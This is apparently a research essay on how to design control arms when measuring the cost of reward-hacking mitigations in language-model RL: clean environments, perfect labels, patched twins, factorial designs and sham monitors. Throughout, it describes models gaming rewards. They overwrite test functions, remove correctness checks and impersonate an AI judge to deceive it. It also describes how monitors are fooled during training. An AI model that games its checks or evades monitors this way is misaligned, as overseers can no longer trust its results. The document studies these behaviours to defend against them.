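Despite these problems, there are good reasons to include a clean arm. It adds little compute. Wong and colleagues report that one run takes about 8 to 12 hours on a single Nvidia H200 GPU, and that the paper involved 670 runs. Ten clean runs in each of three environments make 30, or less than 5% of that total, and the same clean runs can serve as the reference for every mitigation in that environment. They also need no monitor. Finally, the clean arm shows whether the task is learnable at all with the chosen model and settings. Without that information, a low score for a mitigated model would be hard to interpret.

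Low computing time is a reason to include some hack-free arm, but a more closely matched one need not need more of it. In the coding task, a developer could keep the phrase and run the original tests where the model's code cannot reach them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, shows that close matching is practical in a similar setting. The experiment's two arms used the same programming tasks, seeds and amount of computation, and differed only in the test suite that determined the reward.

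Another argument for the clean reference is that it represents what a developer would get by fixing the environment. How well this holds depends on the pair. A developer repairing the coding environment might well delete the phrase about `run_tests()`, since it has no purpose once the tests run elsewhere. In the biography task, resetting the weight on detail is an obvious but incomplete repair. The argument does not hold for medical chat. Real patients do suggest diagnoses, some of them wrong, and nobody would want to use an environment whose training data had no leading questions. A developer who noticed the sycophancy would instead correct the judge that rewards it.

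It is also possible that small differences in wording do not matter, but the evidence is mixed. The untrained model almost never wrote a test function even with the phrase in its prompt, so the phrase by itself has little effect on that model's behaviour. But when *Steering RL Training* tried a longer phrase, which explained that the function raises an error if any test fails, the hacking rate after training was about 21% instead of 79%. That was a single run, and hacking rates vary a lot between runs, but the extra words may have made a large difference.

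A sorting task, one of the toy tasks, gives a more extreme example. Ward and colleagues marked the hack-free prompts with an instruction to reply with only the sorted list. When they replaced that instruction with a less obvious marker, the model copied out the unsorted list on all prompts, including those where this earned nothing, and did not learn to sort. However, both examples concern how wording affects the spread of hacking, while the environment difference depends on how wording affects learning when there is nothing to hack. That effect could be much smaller, and there is very little direct evidence about it.

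A developer often doesn't need to know the exact bias in the clean score, because comparing the naive cost with the largest plausible bias can be enough. In the coding task, a missing phrase is unlikely to account for the large gap between the clean models and those trained with the Qwen3 235B judge, so the developer can safely conclude that this mitigation failed. A small gap is harder to interpret. If the clean score were two points too low, the comparable performance that *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports would hide a real cost of two points. In medical chat, where the clean score is more likely to be too high, a mitigation that matched the clean model would probably be at least as good as it looked. A clean reference can therefore support a claim of low cost if the developer has good reason to believe that its bias makes the mitigation look worse.

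## Perfect labels or the true reward as the reference

Researchers can train the comparison model in the hackable environment, instead of building a clean one, and remove the benefit of hacking by using knowledge that a developer would not normally have. Researchers who built the loophole can run the original tests on every attempt, so they know without error which attempts are hacks. They can then penalise or screen exactly those attempts, or train on the true reward instead of the proxy. This produces a perfect-label reference, a model that trains on the same prompts and problems as the mitigated one.

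### How perfect labels change the measured cost

Let m* stand for a mitigation that uses perfect labels. The cost measured against this reference is:

Y(1, x_hack, m*) − Y(1, x_hack, 1) = [Y(1, x_hack, m*) − Y(0, x_hack, 0)] + target cost

The features of the clean environment, x_clean, no longer appear, so the environment difference is gone. In its place, the bracketed term is the gap between the perfect-label model and a model trained in the patched twin. This gap is zero only if perfect labels affect learning in the same way as repairing the loophole. In the earlier example, the model trained in the patched twin solved 21% and the mitigated model solved 19%. If the perfect-label model solved 20%, the cost would appear to be 1 percentage point instead of 2.

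The size of the bracket depends on how the researchers use the labels. In the coding task, a penalty of 3.0 makes the bracket very small. The table compares the rewards for each kind of attempt with those in a patched twin that runs the original tests in a separate process.

| Attempt | Hackable, no mitigation | Hackable, perfect-label penalty | Patched twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no test function | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
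| Correct, passes its own test function | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct, fails its own faulty test function | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, passes its own test function (the hack) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong in any other way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns differ only for a correct solution with a faulty test function, which should be rare. Training with a perfect-label penalty of this size is therefore almost the same as training on the true reward. It is also close to the arm missing from the coding experiments, which would keep the phrase about `run_tests()` but give hacks no advantage.

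A different penalty would break this equivalence. *Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4.0 for monitors that miss some hacks. With perfect labels, a hack would then earn −0.5, which is less than an honest failure earns. The model would therefore have a reason to avoid test functions, and it would have no such reason in the patched twin.

### Mitigated models that outscored the clean reference

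This equivalence helps explain the surprising result from December 2025, in which models trained with perfect labels outscored the clean reference. *Steering RL Training* trained three seeds per arm for 200 steps and tested each model on 113 held-out problems, with ten answers per problem. The result held for both the penalty and screening, with p < 0.01 in each case. The post shows the scores only in a chart. After training, the penalty models hacked in about 0% of their answers and the screening models in 0.9%.

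One of the researchers' suggestions, that the clean models had also been trying to define test functions, is unlikely because such functions seem to have been very rare in the later samples. The screening arm is also evidence against it, because its models attempted the hack more and more often during training and still beat the clean models.

The researchers also suggested that hacking goes along with poor reasoning. The later study by Wong and colleagues supports this link. In unmonitored runs, 41.7% of hacks included a comment admitting that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient, compared with 7.4% of the clean models' answers. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because a hack is by definition a wrong solution and many of the clean answers were correct. The link could explain why hacking harms an unmitigated model, but not why a mitigated model would beat a clean one, since the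 clean environment gives the same wrong solutions the same low reward.

An extra learning signal from the penalty also seems unlikely to explain why the penalty arm beat the clean reference. A penalty of 3.0 only lowers a hack's reward to that of an ordinary failure, which is what the hack would earn in the clean environment anyway. Such a signal would also help only the penalty arm, yet screening, which applies no penalty, beat the clean reference too.

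The difference in prompts fits the results better, because both perfect-label arms trained with the phrase about `run_tests()`. If that phrase helps models learn, both arms should beat the clean reference, and a clean run with the phrase added should match them.

Chance could also explain the excess. Both comparisons used the same three clean runs, so one weak clean run would have made both mitigations look good, and the second win adds little evidence to the first. The p-values do not rule this out, because the test averages over seeds before comparing problems. If chance is the explanation, the excess should shrink or disappear with more seeds.

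Wong and colleagues had the data to check this, with more seeds and a larger test set. They report that more accurate simulated monitors led to better performance, and they plot the results next to the clean reference, but they do not repeat the claim that perfect labels beat clean training. They also conclude that no intervention fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. A penalty arm that did both would contradict this conclusion, unless it refers only to realistic monitors. The advantage over clean training is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

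### Adding errors to perfect labels

Perfect labels also let researchers measure how much labelling mistakes worsen results. Both studies randomly flipped some labels to simulate monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy, and the later one also tested 50%, which is no better than chance.

Across the perfect, simulated and realistic monitors in *Steering RL Training*, performance rose with the monitor's accuracy during training (correlation 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties). At equal accuracy, screening led to scores 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This is probably because GRPO gives a whole answer a single reward, so a penalty from a false alarm discourages everything in a good solution. Under screening, the model only loses the chance to learn from that solution. Penalties were better at preventing hacks, though.

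Wong and colleagues found that the simulated monitors at 70% and 90% did as well as or better than realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training, both at preventing hacking and at preserving performance. They attribute this to the pattern of errors. Random errors give the model nothing to exploit, but it can learn what fools a real judge or probe. On this reading, researchers could split the cost of a realistic monitor in two:

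score with perfect labels − score with the real monitor = [perfect labels − simulated monitor] + [simulated monitor − real monitor]

The first bracket would be the cost of random mistakes and the second the cost of mistakes that the model can exploit.

This works only if the simulated and real monitors make similar mistakes at the start, and equal accuracy doesn't ensure that. Before training, the judge based on Qwen3 235B was about 86% accurate, catching 67% of hacks and wrongly flagging 3.5% of other attempts. A simulated monitor with 86% accuracy would catch 86% of hacks and wrongly flag 14% of other attempts, so it would intervene far more often. Wong and colleagues also found that monitors need to intervene often enough to suppress hacking. Some of the simulated monitors' advantage may therefore come from catching more hacks from the start.

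### Why perfect labels can still produce a hacking model

In the December experiments, screening with perfect labels left a hacking rate of 0.9%, and the rate rose slowly in some runs. Wong and colleagues report that when training was twice as long, hacking broke out in four of ten seeds, even though the labels were correct and screening removed every hack from the updates.

This happens because only wrong solutions count as hacks. A correct solution that also defines a test function stays in the update and earns the full reward.

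A hypothetical example shows how this selection encourages the habit. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts define a test function that always passes, and the function has no effect on whether the solution is correct. Two of the 8 attempts with the function are correct, as are two of the 8 without it. The labels identify the 6 incorrect attempts with the function as hacks.

| | Perfect-label penalty | Perfect-label screening |
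|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a correct solution | +1.73 | +1.22 |
| Advantage of an honest failure | −0.58 | −0.82 |
| Advantage of a hack | −0.58 | none (excluded) |
| Total for the 8 attempts with a test function | 0 | +2.45 |
| Total for the 8 attempts without one | 0 | −2.45 |

Under the penalty, the gains and losses cancel, so test functions become neither more nor less likely. Under screening, the only remaining attempts with a test function are correct, so the update makes test functions more likely even though they contributed nothing. As test functions become more common, more of the model's wrong answers contain one and become hacks. If every attempt eventually contained one, screening would remove all the failures. The remaining attempts would all earn 3.5, so every advantage would be zero and the model would stop learning the task.

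A screened model like this would be a poor reference, and using it would probably understate how much performance the mitigation under test loses. Researchers could avoid the problem by flagging every attempt that defines a test function, but this would also discard some correct solutions. For a similar reason, when Wong and colleagues used screening in their other environments, they paired it with a monitor that flags generously, so that screening would also remove most attempted hacks.

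Labels can also be correct for every answer but miss the reasoning behind it. In one coding experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini problems with an incorrect test and told it to pass the tests even if that required a special case. They kept only the honest solutions, then trained the model on them without the instruction. The model hacked more often afterwards, probably because many of the solutions came with reasoning about how to pass the tests. Training on the same data made GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, hack less. Such reasoning has less opportunity to affect training in Wong and colleagues' coding task, because their model answers without a separate reasoning stage.

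### The true reward as a ceiling

Sometimes the proxy reward comes from a language model's judgement instead of tests, and the loophole is whatever fools that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging whether each solution was correct. Without a countermeasure, the model learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent.

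The mitigation was debate, in which the same model also played a critic that read each solution and argued against it under a limit of 50 to 150 words. The judge then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. As a reference, the researchers trained the model on the true reward, using a program that compared its final answer with the known answer.

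| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge with debate | 74.74% | 4 |
| True reward | 77.30% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues summarise these results as the "performance gap recovered":

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

On this scale, the model trained with the judge alone is at 0% and the model trained on the true reward is at 100%. This makes it easier to compare tasks with different score ranges, but it doesn't show how large the effects are. Here debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points and left it 2.6 points below the reference.

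The ratio is also sensitive to error in the reference, which was a single run. If the reference's true peak accuracy were 75.85%, the lower 95% confidence limit, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If it were the same distance above the estimate, debate would have recovered 34%. This range leaves out the uncertainty in the other two scores and how much a second true-reward run might differ from the first.

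The reference differs from the debate arm in several ways besides the absence of hacking. The answer checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, while the judge's votes vary and include mistakes unrelated to hacking. Replacing the judge with the checker removes this noise along with the loophole. Debate also required a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The rest trained the critic, which shared the solver's parameters and may have interfered with the solver's learning.

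These differences probably favour the true-reward arm, so the 2.6 points likely overstate the damage from the judge's remaining exploitable errors. A developer choosing between debate and an answer checker would want to count all of these disadvantages. But few developers face this choice, because anyone with a reliable answer checker has little need for a judge.

### Perfectly filtered training data

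Researchers can also apply perfect labels before training starts. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate recorded solutions, they can delete every recorded hack. Ward and colleagues call this "oracle filtering" and compare a version of gradient routing against it as the ideal case. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of AI agents doing coding tasks, and half of the recordings contained hacks. The oracle-filtered model trained only on the honest half. The gradient-routed model trained on all the recordings, with labels for only a fifth of the hacks.

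The researchers then tested the models on 99 held-out tasks with a prompt that explicitly asked for hacks. The model trained with gradient routing solved about as many tasks honestly as the oracle-filtered model, so by this comparison gradient routing did not reduce honest performance. The gradient-routed model never hacked, whereas the oracle-filtered model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, about as often as before training. Filtering had kept the model from learning new hacks but had not stopped it from hacking on request.

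That willingness isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that refuses to hack when told to is disobeying its user, as Ward and colleagues point out. But it complicates the comparison, because a model that hacks in 30% of its attempts has fewer chances to solve tasks honestly, and its solve rate under this prompt may understate its ability. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the ranking was less clear. A version that had the extra neurons but did not route the flagged hacks solved more tasks than gradient routing. Each method had only one seed, so small differences in solve rate mean little.

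Perfect filtering worked better as a reference in *Countdown-Code*, which introduced the arithmetic environment that Ward and colleagues used for their main experiment. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All the solutions passed the tests, but about 1.2% did so by hacking. Reinforcement learning on the proxy reward then raised the model's hacking rate to 96%. When the researchers removed the hacks before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any condition.

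They compared this with three mitigations that act during reinforcement learning, all of which brought hacking below 20%:

- A mild instruction not to modify the tests left the true score near 40%, and a stricter one reduced it to zero.
- Inoculation prompting lowered the true score early in training, and it recovered only partly.
- Penalties allowed the true score to recover and keep improving. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on other coding problems, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval.

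The filtered run closely matches these mitigated runs. It shares their environment, proxy reward, reinforcement learning and almost 99% of their fine-tuning data. The loophole stays open, but the model hardly uses it. This approach works only if the model doesn't find the hack by itself. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack anyway. For models like these, filtered data would not provide a hack-free reference.

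The 78% is also only the best result among the conditions Khalifa and colleagues tried. A correct solution earned a reward of 1 and a failure earned 0, while their penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 left a hack with 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A penalty of 1 would have amounted to training on the true reward, but they left it out because in practice it would require checking the correctness of every attempt. Their results therefore do not show how the filtered run compares with training on the true reward.

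The missing condition matters because raising the penalty from 0.75 to 1 has a larger effect than it appears to. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so a single hack alongside 15 failures gets the same advantage whether it earns 1 or 0.25. With a penalty of 1, the hack earns the same reward as the failures and gets no advantage. The smaller penalties therefore discourage hacking only when the group also contains a correct solution.

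### Why these references are not upper limits

A run that trains on the true reward can fall short of the highest true score any policy could achieve, because its algorithm, data and number of steps limit it, and another run may do better.

One reason is that the true reward can be a poor training signal. In the coding task, it gives no credit for a solution that passes nine tests out of ten, so the model learns almost nothing from a group of attempts if none is fully correct. When Wong and colleagues made the reward proportional to the share of tests passed, final performance was slightly better, even though they still counted only solutions that passed every test. A model trained with a mitigation that happened to add partial credit could therefore outperform one trained on the true reward.

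Training on the true reward can also go wrong without any hacking. In the mathematics experiments, reward on the training problems began to fall about 40% of the way through the true-reward run. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data, a true-reward run learned the training problems faster but did worse on held-out ones. A debate run with plenty of data could in principle beat a true-reward run with little data.

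Filtering has a different weakness, because it discards whatever else a model could have learned from the recordings that contain hacks. An agent that cheats at the end of a long coding task may first have explored the files and fixed real errors. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, oracle filtering removed half of the recordings, so a method that learned from the useful parts of that half could outperform oracle filtering.

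A mitigated model can therefore beat its reference, in which case the performance gap recovered exceeds 100%. Both perfect-label arms in *Steering RL Training* would have exceeded 100% if the clean models had been used as the ceiling.

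## Matched environments and crossed experiments

In the coding task, a model trained with perfect labels comes close to one trained in the patched twin environment only if the penalty is set correctly. Building the twin is more direct and requires only a small change to the grader.

### Building the patched twin

In the coding task, the grader runs the setup code that defines the tests before it runs the model's answer, so the answer can overwrite the tests. *Steering RL Training* notes that researchers could plausibly make this mistake. In the twin, the grader could run the answer first and define the original `run_tests()` afterwards. Running the original tests in a separate process is safer, because an answer can interfere with Python in other ways, such as redefining how `==` works.

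Everything else stays the same:

- the prompts, including the phrase about `run_tests()`, which remains true because the grader still calls a function with that name
- the training problems, in the same order for each seed
- the rewards for valid code and for passing the tests
- the training settings, including a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ and a limit of 1,536 tokens (word pieces) per answer

The settings should stay fixed even if others would suit the twin better, because retuning would add another difference between the arms.

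Before training, the developer can score a batch of stored attempts with both graders. The rewards should differ only for attempts that define `run_tests()`. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) uses a similar check when it repairs weak tests. A new test counts as a repair only if the reference solution passes it and the known exploit fails it. A language model also judges whether each test blocks the exploit, but the study runs the test on the exploit as well.

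The untrained model should also solve about as many problems in the twin as in the hackable environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made this comparison with models that were already trained. Hardening a set of agent tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed at about 83%. The hardening therefore did not make the tasks noticeably more difficult for those models, although a model might still learn a different amount from the hardened version during training.

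If the match is good, two runs with the same seed should start out almost identical. The untrained model tries the hack in about one in 1,100 answers, so with 256 answers per step, the first answer that the two graders could score differently would appear after roughly four steps.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds pairs in the opposite direction, starting with an ordinary environment and adding a wrapper that contains known hacks. One wrapper gives the agent a mock file system with a hidden solution file and a source file with a logical bug. The task reward is the same with and without the wrapper. But the wrapped version can give the agent more to see and do, so the original environment is a clean reference, not a patched twin. A patched twin would keep the file system, fix the bug and replace the solution with something useless.

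### Where the match fails

Models can still try the hack in the twin. An attempt that overwrites the tests without solving the problem earns the same there as any other failure, so it wastes one of the 16 attempts. This hardly matters in the coding task, where such attempts are rare at first, but it matters more in a LeetCode variant from Ward and colleagues. The prompt in that variant includes an editable test file, and the starting model hacked in 11.5% of its answers, or almost two in every 16. Without the file, some of those attempts might have been honest.

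Keeping the file in the twin is right for measuring the cost of a mitigation, because the hackable environment has the same file. But a developer who repaired the environment would probably delete the file as well, and might then get a better model than one trained in the twin.

Other loopholes may remain after the patch. A grader that nobody can overwrite still rewards wrong code if its tests are too weak to catch the error. In Countdown, the arithmetic task, a model can replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check that it used each number once, or substitute an easier problem. When Ward and colleagues penalised only the always-passing tests, the model stopped writing them and learned to remove the check instead, in about 26% of its attempts. A twin that repaired only the always-passing tests would probably have the same result, so the model meant to serve as the hack-free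 reference would still hack. The developer therefore has to search the twin's runs for every known kind of hack, including those the patch was not meant to stop.

Some loopholes can't be patched without changing the rest of the task. In the biography task, removing the double weight on detail also changes the reward scale. When the reward comes from a judge model that the trained model has learned to exploit, closing the loophole means replacing the judge, and a new judge will also score honest answers differently.

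### Crossing the environment with the mitigation

The twin makes it possible to measure the target cost. A further arm, the twin with the mitigation switched on, separates the overhead from the damage done by hacks that get through. The result is a factorial design, an experiment that runs every combination of two or more factors. Take the earlier invented scores, but suppose that hacking does more damage and leaves the unmitigated model at 8% instead of 10%:

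| | Mitigation off | Mitigation on | Effect of the mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched twin | 21% | 20% | −1 point |
| Hackable environment | 8% | 19% | +11 points |

The overhead is 1 point, and in the hackable environment the mitigation rescues 11 points from hacking. The difference between the two effects is called the interaction:

interaction = (19 − 8) − (20 − 21) = 11 + 1 = 12 points

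Reading down the columns gives the same number. The loophole lowers the score by 13 points without the mitigation (21 − 8) and by 1 point with it (20 − 19), so the mitigation prevents 12 of the 13 points of damage. Its overhead is 1 point.

These scores also explain the whole gap between the mitigated model and the clean reference model, which solved 24%:

24 − 19 = (24 − 21) + (21 − 20) + (20 − 19) = 3 + 1 + 1

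Three points come from the difference between the environments, 1 from the overhead and 1 from the loophole that is still open. This calculation switches the mitigation on before it opens the loophole. The opposite order is just as valid arithmetically but gives very different shares:

| Order of the changes | Loss assigned to the mitigation | Loss assigned to the loophole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
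| Mitigation, then loophole | 21 − 20 = 1 | 20 − 19 = 1 | 2 |
| Loophole, then mitigation | 8 − 19 = −11 | 21 − 8 = 13 | 2 |

The shares differ between the two orders by 12 points, which is the size of the interaction, and would be equal only if the interaction were zero. Both orders are valid. Opening the loophole first suits a developer who already has a hacking model and wants to know what the mitigation would recover, while switching on the mitigation first suits one who wants to know what a mitigation would cost in an environment that might have no loophole.

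The 3 points attributed to the environment difference also depend on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose the mitigation gives 22% in the clean reference environment because the monitor raises more false alarms there. Adding the mitigation before changing the environment would split the gap into 2 points for the mitigation, 2 for the environment and 1 for the loophole.

### A crossed experiment with inoculation prompting

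Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) came close to this design with supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained the small model Qwen-2-7B on Python problems with solutions that either hard-coded the answer to a visible test or solved the problem properly. They trained on each kind of data with and without an instruction asking for code that works only on the visible test.

On the hacked data, the instruction raised the share of correct solutions and reduced hacking. Two of the four instructions produced a better model than the starting model, even though every training example was a hack. The researchers suggest that the model could still learn code syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. On the clean data, they found no significant loss of performance in this setting or their three others. This suggests a small overhead, but the result depends on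 the measure. On a separate test of instruction following, inoculation made no difference to the coding model but lowered the score of a model trained on Reddit replies.

The result does not carry over easily to reinforcement learning. In *Steering RL Training*, the inoculation prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced performance the most. The post had no arm with inoculation in a clean environment, so the loss could be overhead from the prompt, damage from the remaining hacks, or both.

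Adding that arm would not fully resolve the problem, because an inoculation prompt makes little sense in a patched twin. Ward and colleagues tried one prompt that told the model to always redefine the checking function to return True. In a twin that ignores the redefinition, a model that follows this instruction without solving the puzzle gets no reward. Its low score would then reflect a mismatch between the prompt and the environment, a combination no developer would use. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the recorded solutions are the same whatever the prompt asks for.

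### How a monitor can do harm with nothing to catch

For penalties and screening, by contrast, running the twin with the mitigation on is realistic. Nearly every flag there is a false alarm. At its initial false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the Qwen3 235B judge would wrongly flag about 9 of the 256 attempts in each step.

False alarms can do damage on wrong answers as well as correct ones. Suppose that all 16 attempts at a problem fail and the monitor wrongly flags one of them. With a penalty of 3.0, the flagged attempt gets a reward of −2.5 and the others get 0.5. The flagged attempt then has an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others has +0.26. Without the monitor, all 16 would have had an advantage of zero. The penalty therefore reinforces 15 wrong answers for not being flagged.

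Wong and colleagues saw an extreme version of this. Twelve of their 670 runs collapsed into useless answers, mostly in arms with a monitor. In a typical case, the monitor penalised most attempts at a problem but did not flag a few worthless answers, such as a function that returns its input. Those answers received more reward than honest failures, so training made them more common. These runs took place in the hackable environment, but in the example Wong and colleagues examine, almost all the flagged attempts were false alarms. The same collapse could therefore happen in a patched twin, where it would count entirely as overhead.

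### Lessons from factorial trials

Researchers in medicine and economics often use factorial designs to test two treatments with the sample size needed to test one. They average the effect of each treatment over both levels of the other, which is efficient if the treatments do not interact. In the example above, the average effect of the mitigation is (−1 + 11)/2 = +5 points, which does not match its effect in either environment.

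Leaving interactions out of the analysis of a factorial experiment is a common mistake. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2023) reviewed 27 factorial experiments from leading economics journals and found that 19 had done this. With the interactions included, more than half of the results in those papers lost statistical significance. A mitigation is meant to interact with the loophole, so researchers should always report separate scores for all four combinations: with and without the mitigation, and with and without the loophole.

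Estimating the effects separately requires more runs. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 1 point, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the overhead and 2 points for the interaction. The experiment would then easily detect the 12-point interaction but could not distinguish the 1-point overhead from zero.

### Sham mitigations

A monitor's overhead could come from how many attempts it flags or from which ones. A sham monitor can separate the two. It flags attempts at random, at the same rate as the real monitor, and the developer penalises or drops them in the same way. Suppose the twin's model scores 21% without a monitor, 20.7% with the sham and 20% with the real monitor. Then 0.3 points of the overhead come from how many attempts are flagged, and the other 0.7 points come from which ones the real monitor flags, perhaps because it tends to flag unusual but correct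 solutions.

The sham works like a placebo pill, which looks like the drug but lacks the active ingredient. A closer parallel is the dismantling trial in psychotherapy, which compares a full treatment with a version that lacks one component. *A Component Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression* (Jacobson et al., 1996) assigned 150 patients to complete cognitive therapy or to one of two reduced versions. The complete therapy did no better than its behavioural component alone. However, a trial with about 50 patients per group can easily miss a small difference, as can a comparison between a few training runs.

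Ward and colleagues included a version of gradient routing with the routing removed. It kept the added neurons, the extra practice problems and the deletion after training, but did not use the monitor and let every attempt update both sets of neurons. On Countdown, this version matched the full method's true score but still hacked in roughly 22% of attempts, compared with 1.6% for the full method. The routing therefore removed most of the hacking on that task without visibly lowering the true score. On the Python exercises in HumanEval, the version without routing scored 72.5% and the full method 68.9%, so the routing may have lowered the score there by a few points.

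A sham penalty lowers the expected reward of every attempt by the same amount, so it doesn't favour any kind of answer. But it adds noise to the rewards, and GRPO divides by their spread. In a group with 4 correct solutions among 16 attempts, the advantage of a correct solution is normally 2.31 higher than that of a failure. If a sham flags 3.5% of attempts, this gap shrinks by 8%, to about 2.13. If it flags 30%, the gap shrinks by 31%, to about 1.59. The overhead from random flags should therefore be small for a monitor that rarely flags attempts and considerable for one that often does.

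*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports this. It added random errors to a reward and recorded the best average unit-test score in each run. That score was 0.892 when 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones got the wrong reward, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. Each condition used the same single seed, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

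The real monitor's rate is hard to match because it changes during training. In one run with a sensitive probe, Wong and colleagues saw the share of flagged attempts fall from about 60% to nearly zero, although the model never hacked. A sham monitor with a constant rate would flag too few attempts early in training and too many later. The developer could instead pair each sham run with a real one and flag the same number of attempts at each step.

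A sham monitor whose flags follow the timing of a different run is an example of what psychologists call a yoked control. Church (1964), in *Systematic Effect of Random Error in the Yoked Control Design*, showed that chance differences between paired animals can produce a consistent difference between the groups. The same problem could arise here because the real monitor responds to the model in its own run and the sham does not.

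### Why a sham may not be inert

Experiments on inoculation prompting also need a sham prompt, which gives an instruction unrelated to hacking. Wichers and colleagues used shams such as an instruction not to write any code in C#, and these worked much worse than the real inoculation prompts. The effect of inoculation therefore doesn't come only from the difference between the training and test prompts.

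But an irrelevant instruction can have its own effect. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied seven inoculation setups and found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so that the behaviour appears less often without it. This affects useful skills as well as hacks. Some of the apparent performance loss from inoculation may therefore come from using any fixed prompt. Rewording the inoculation prompt from one example to the next helped the useful behaviour carry over to the test, but also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour.

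*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the improvement for this model but found little effect, or even a harmful one, on a Llama model.

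Researchers disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have memorised parts of the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems after seeing only the first 60% of each. The training algorithm may also amplify habits the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that some random updates reinforce useful behaviour if the starting model can already produce it.

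A sham monitor keeps the correct reward and only adds noise, so its effect should be much smaller. Still, Wong and colleagues and Ward and colleagues both used Qwen models in their main experiments, and a sham could conceivably raise such a model's score. The experiment therefore needs an arm with no monitor as well as the sham. Similarly, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001), in *Is the Placebo Powerless?*, could estimate the effect of medical placebos only from trials that also had an untreated group. They found little effect on most outcomes, apart from possible small benefits for pain and other self-reported symptoms.

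Researchers could compare a new mitigation with an established one instead of a sham, as in an active-control trial. Temple and Ellenberg (2000), in *Placebo-Controlled Trials and Active-Control Trials in the Evaluation of New Treatments*, warned that a tie in such a trial can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Similarly, two mitigations may tie because the model never found the hack in those runs, so the experiment still needs its unmitigated arm.

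### Monitors with random errors

The simulated monitors that Wong and colleagues built by flipping correct labels at random look like shams, but only the least accurate one comes close. Youden's index makes the difference clear:

J = share of hacks flagged − share of other attempts flagged

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to measure how far a checker is from random guessing. A true sham has J = 0 at any flagging rate. The 90% accurate monitor flags 90% of hacks and 10% of other attempts, so its J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. J is 0.4 for the 70% monitor and 0 for the 50% monitor.

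With a penalty of 3.0 and a 35% chance that an honest attempt succeeds, the average rewards are:

| Monitor | J | Hack | Honest attempt | Hack minus honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.50 | 1.55 | +1.95 |
| 50% accurate | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 | +1.95 |
| 70% accurate | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.65 | +0.75 |
| 90% accurate | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 |

The last column equals 1.95 − 3J. The 50% monitor takes 1.5 points from both kinds of attempt, so hacking keeps the same advantage it had without a monitor. Only the 90% monitor makes honest attempts score higher than hacks. Wong and colleagues write that performance after training followed the expected value of hacking, and more accurate simulated monitors also led to less hacking.

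The index also helps explain why the 70% monitor did at least as well as the real ones. Before training, the Qwen3 235B judge had a J of about 0.64, well above the 70% monitor's 0.4, so the judge's initial error rates do not account for the result. This supports the view that the model learned to fool the judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% over the first three seeds.

*Steering RL Training* found the opposite ranking. A penalty from a probe with 80% accuracy prevented hacking in all three runs, while hacking occurred in one of three runs with the simulated 90% monitor. That probe was trained on hacks from the same environment, whereas the later study's standard probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. The different training data could explain the opposite rankings, as could the small number of runs.

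None of these arms measures the overhead of a real monitor. The 70% and 90% monitors carry information about which attempts are hacks, so they are weakened mitigations, not shams. The 50% monitor carries no such information, but it flags half of all attempts, about 14 times the judge's false-alarm rate. All three also ran in the hackable environment, where a low score can come from hacking as well as from disrupted learning. A true sham would run in the patched twin and flag attempts at the real monitor's rate.

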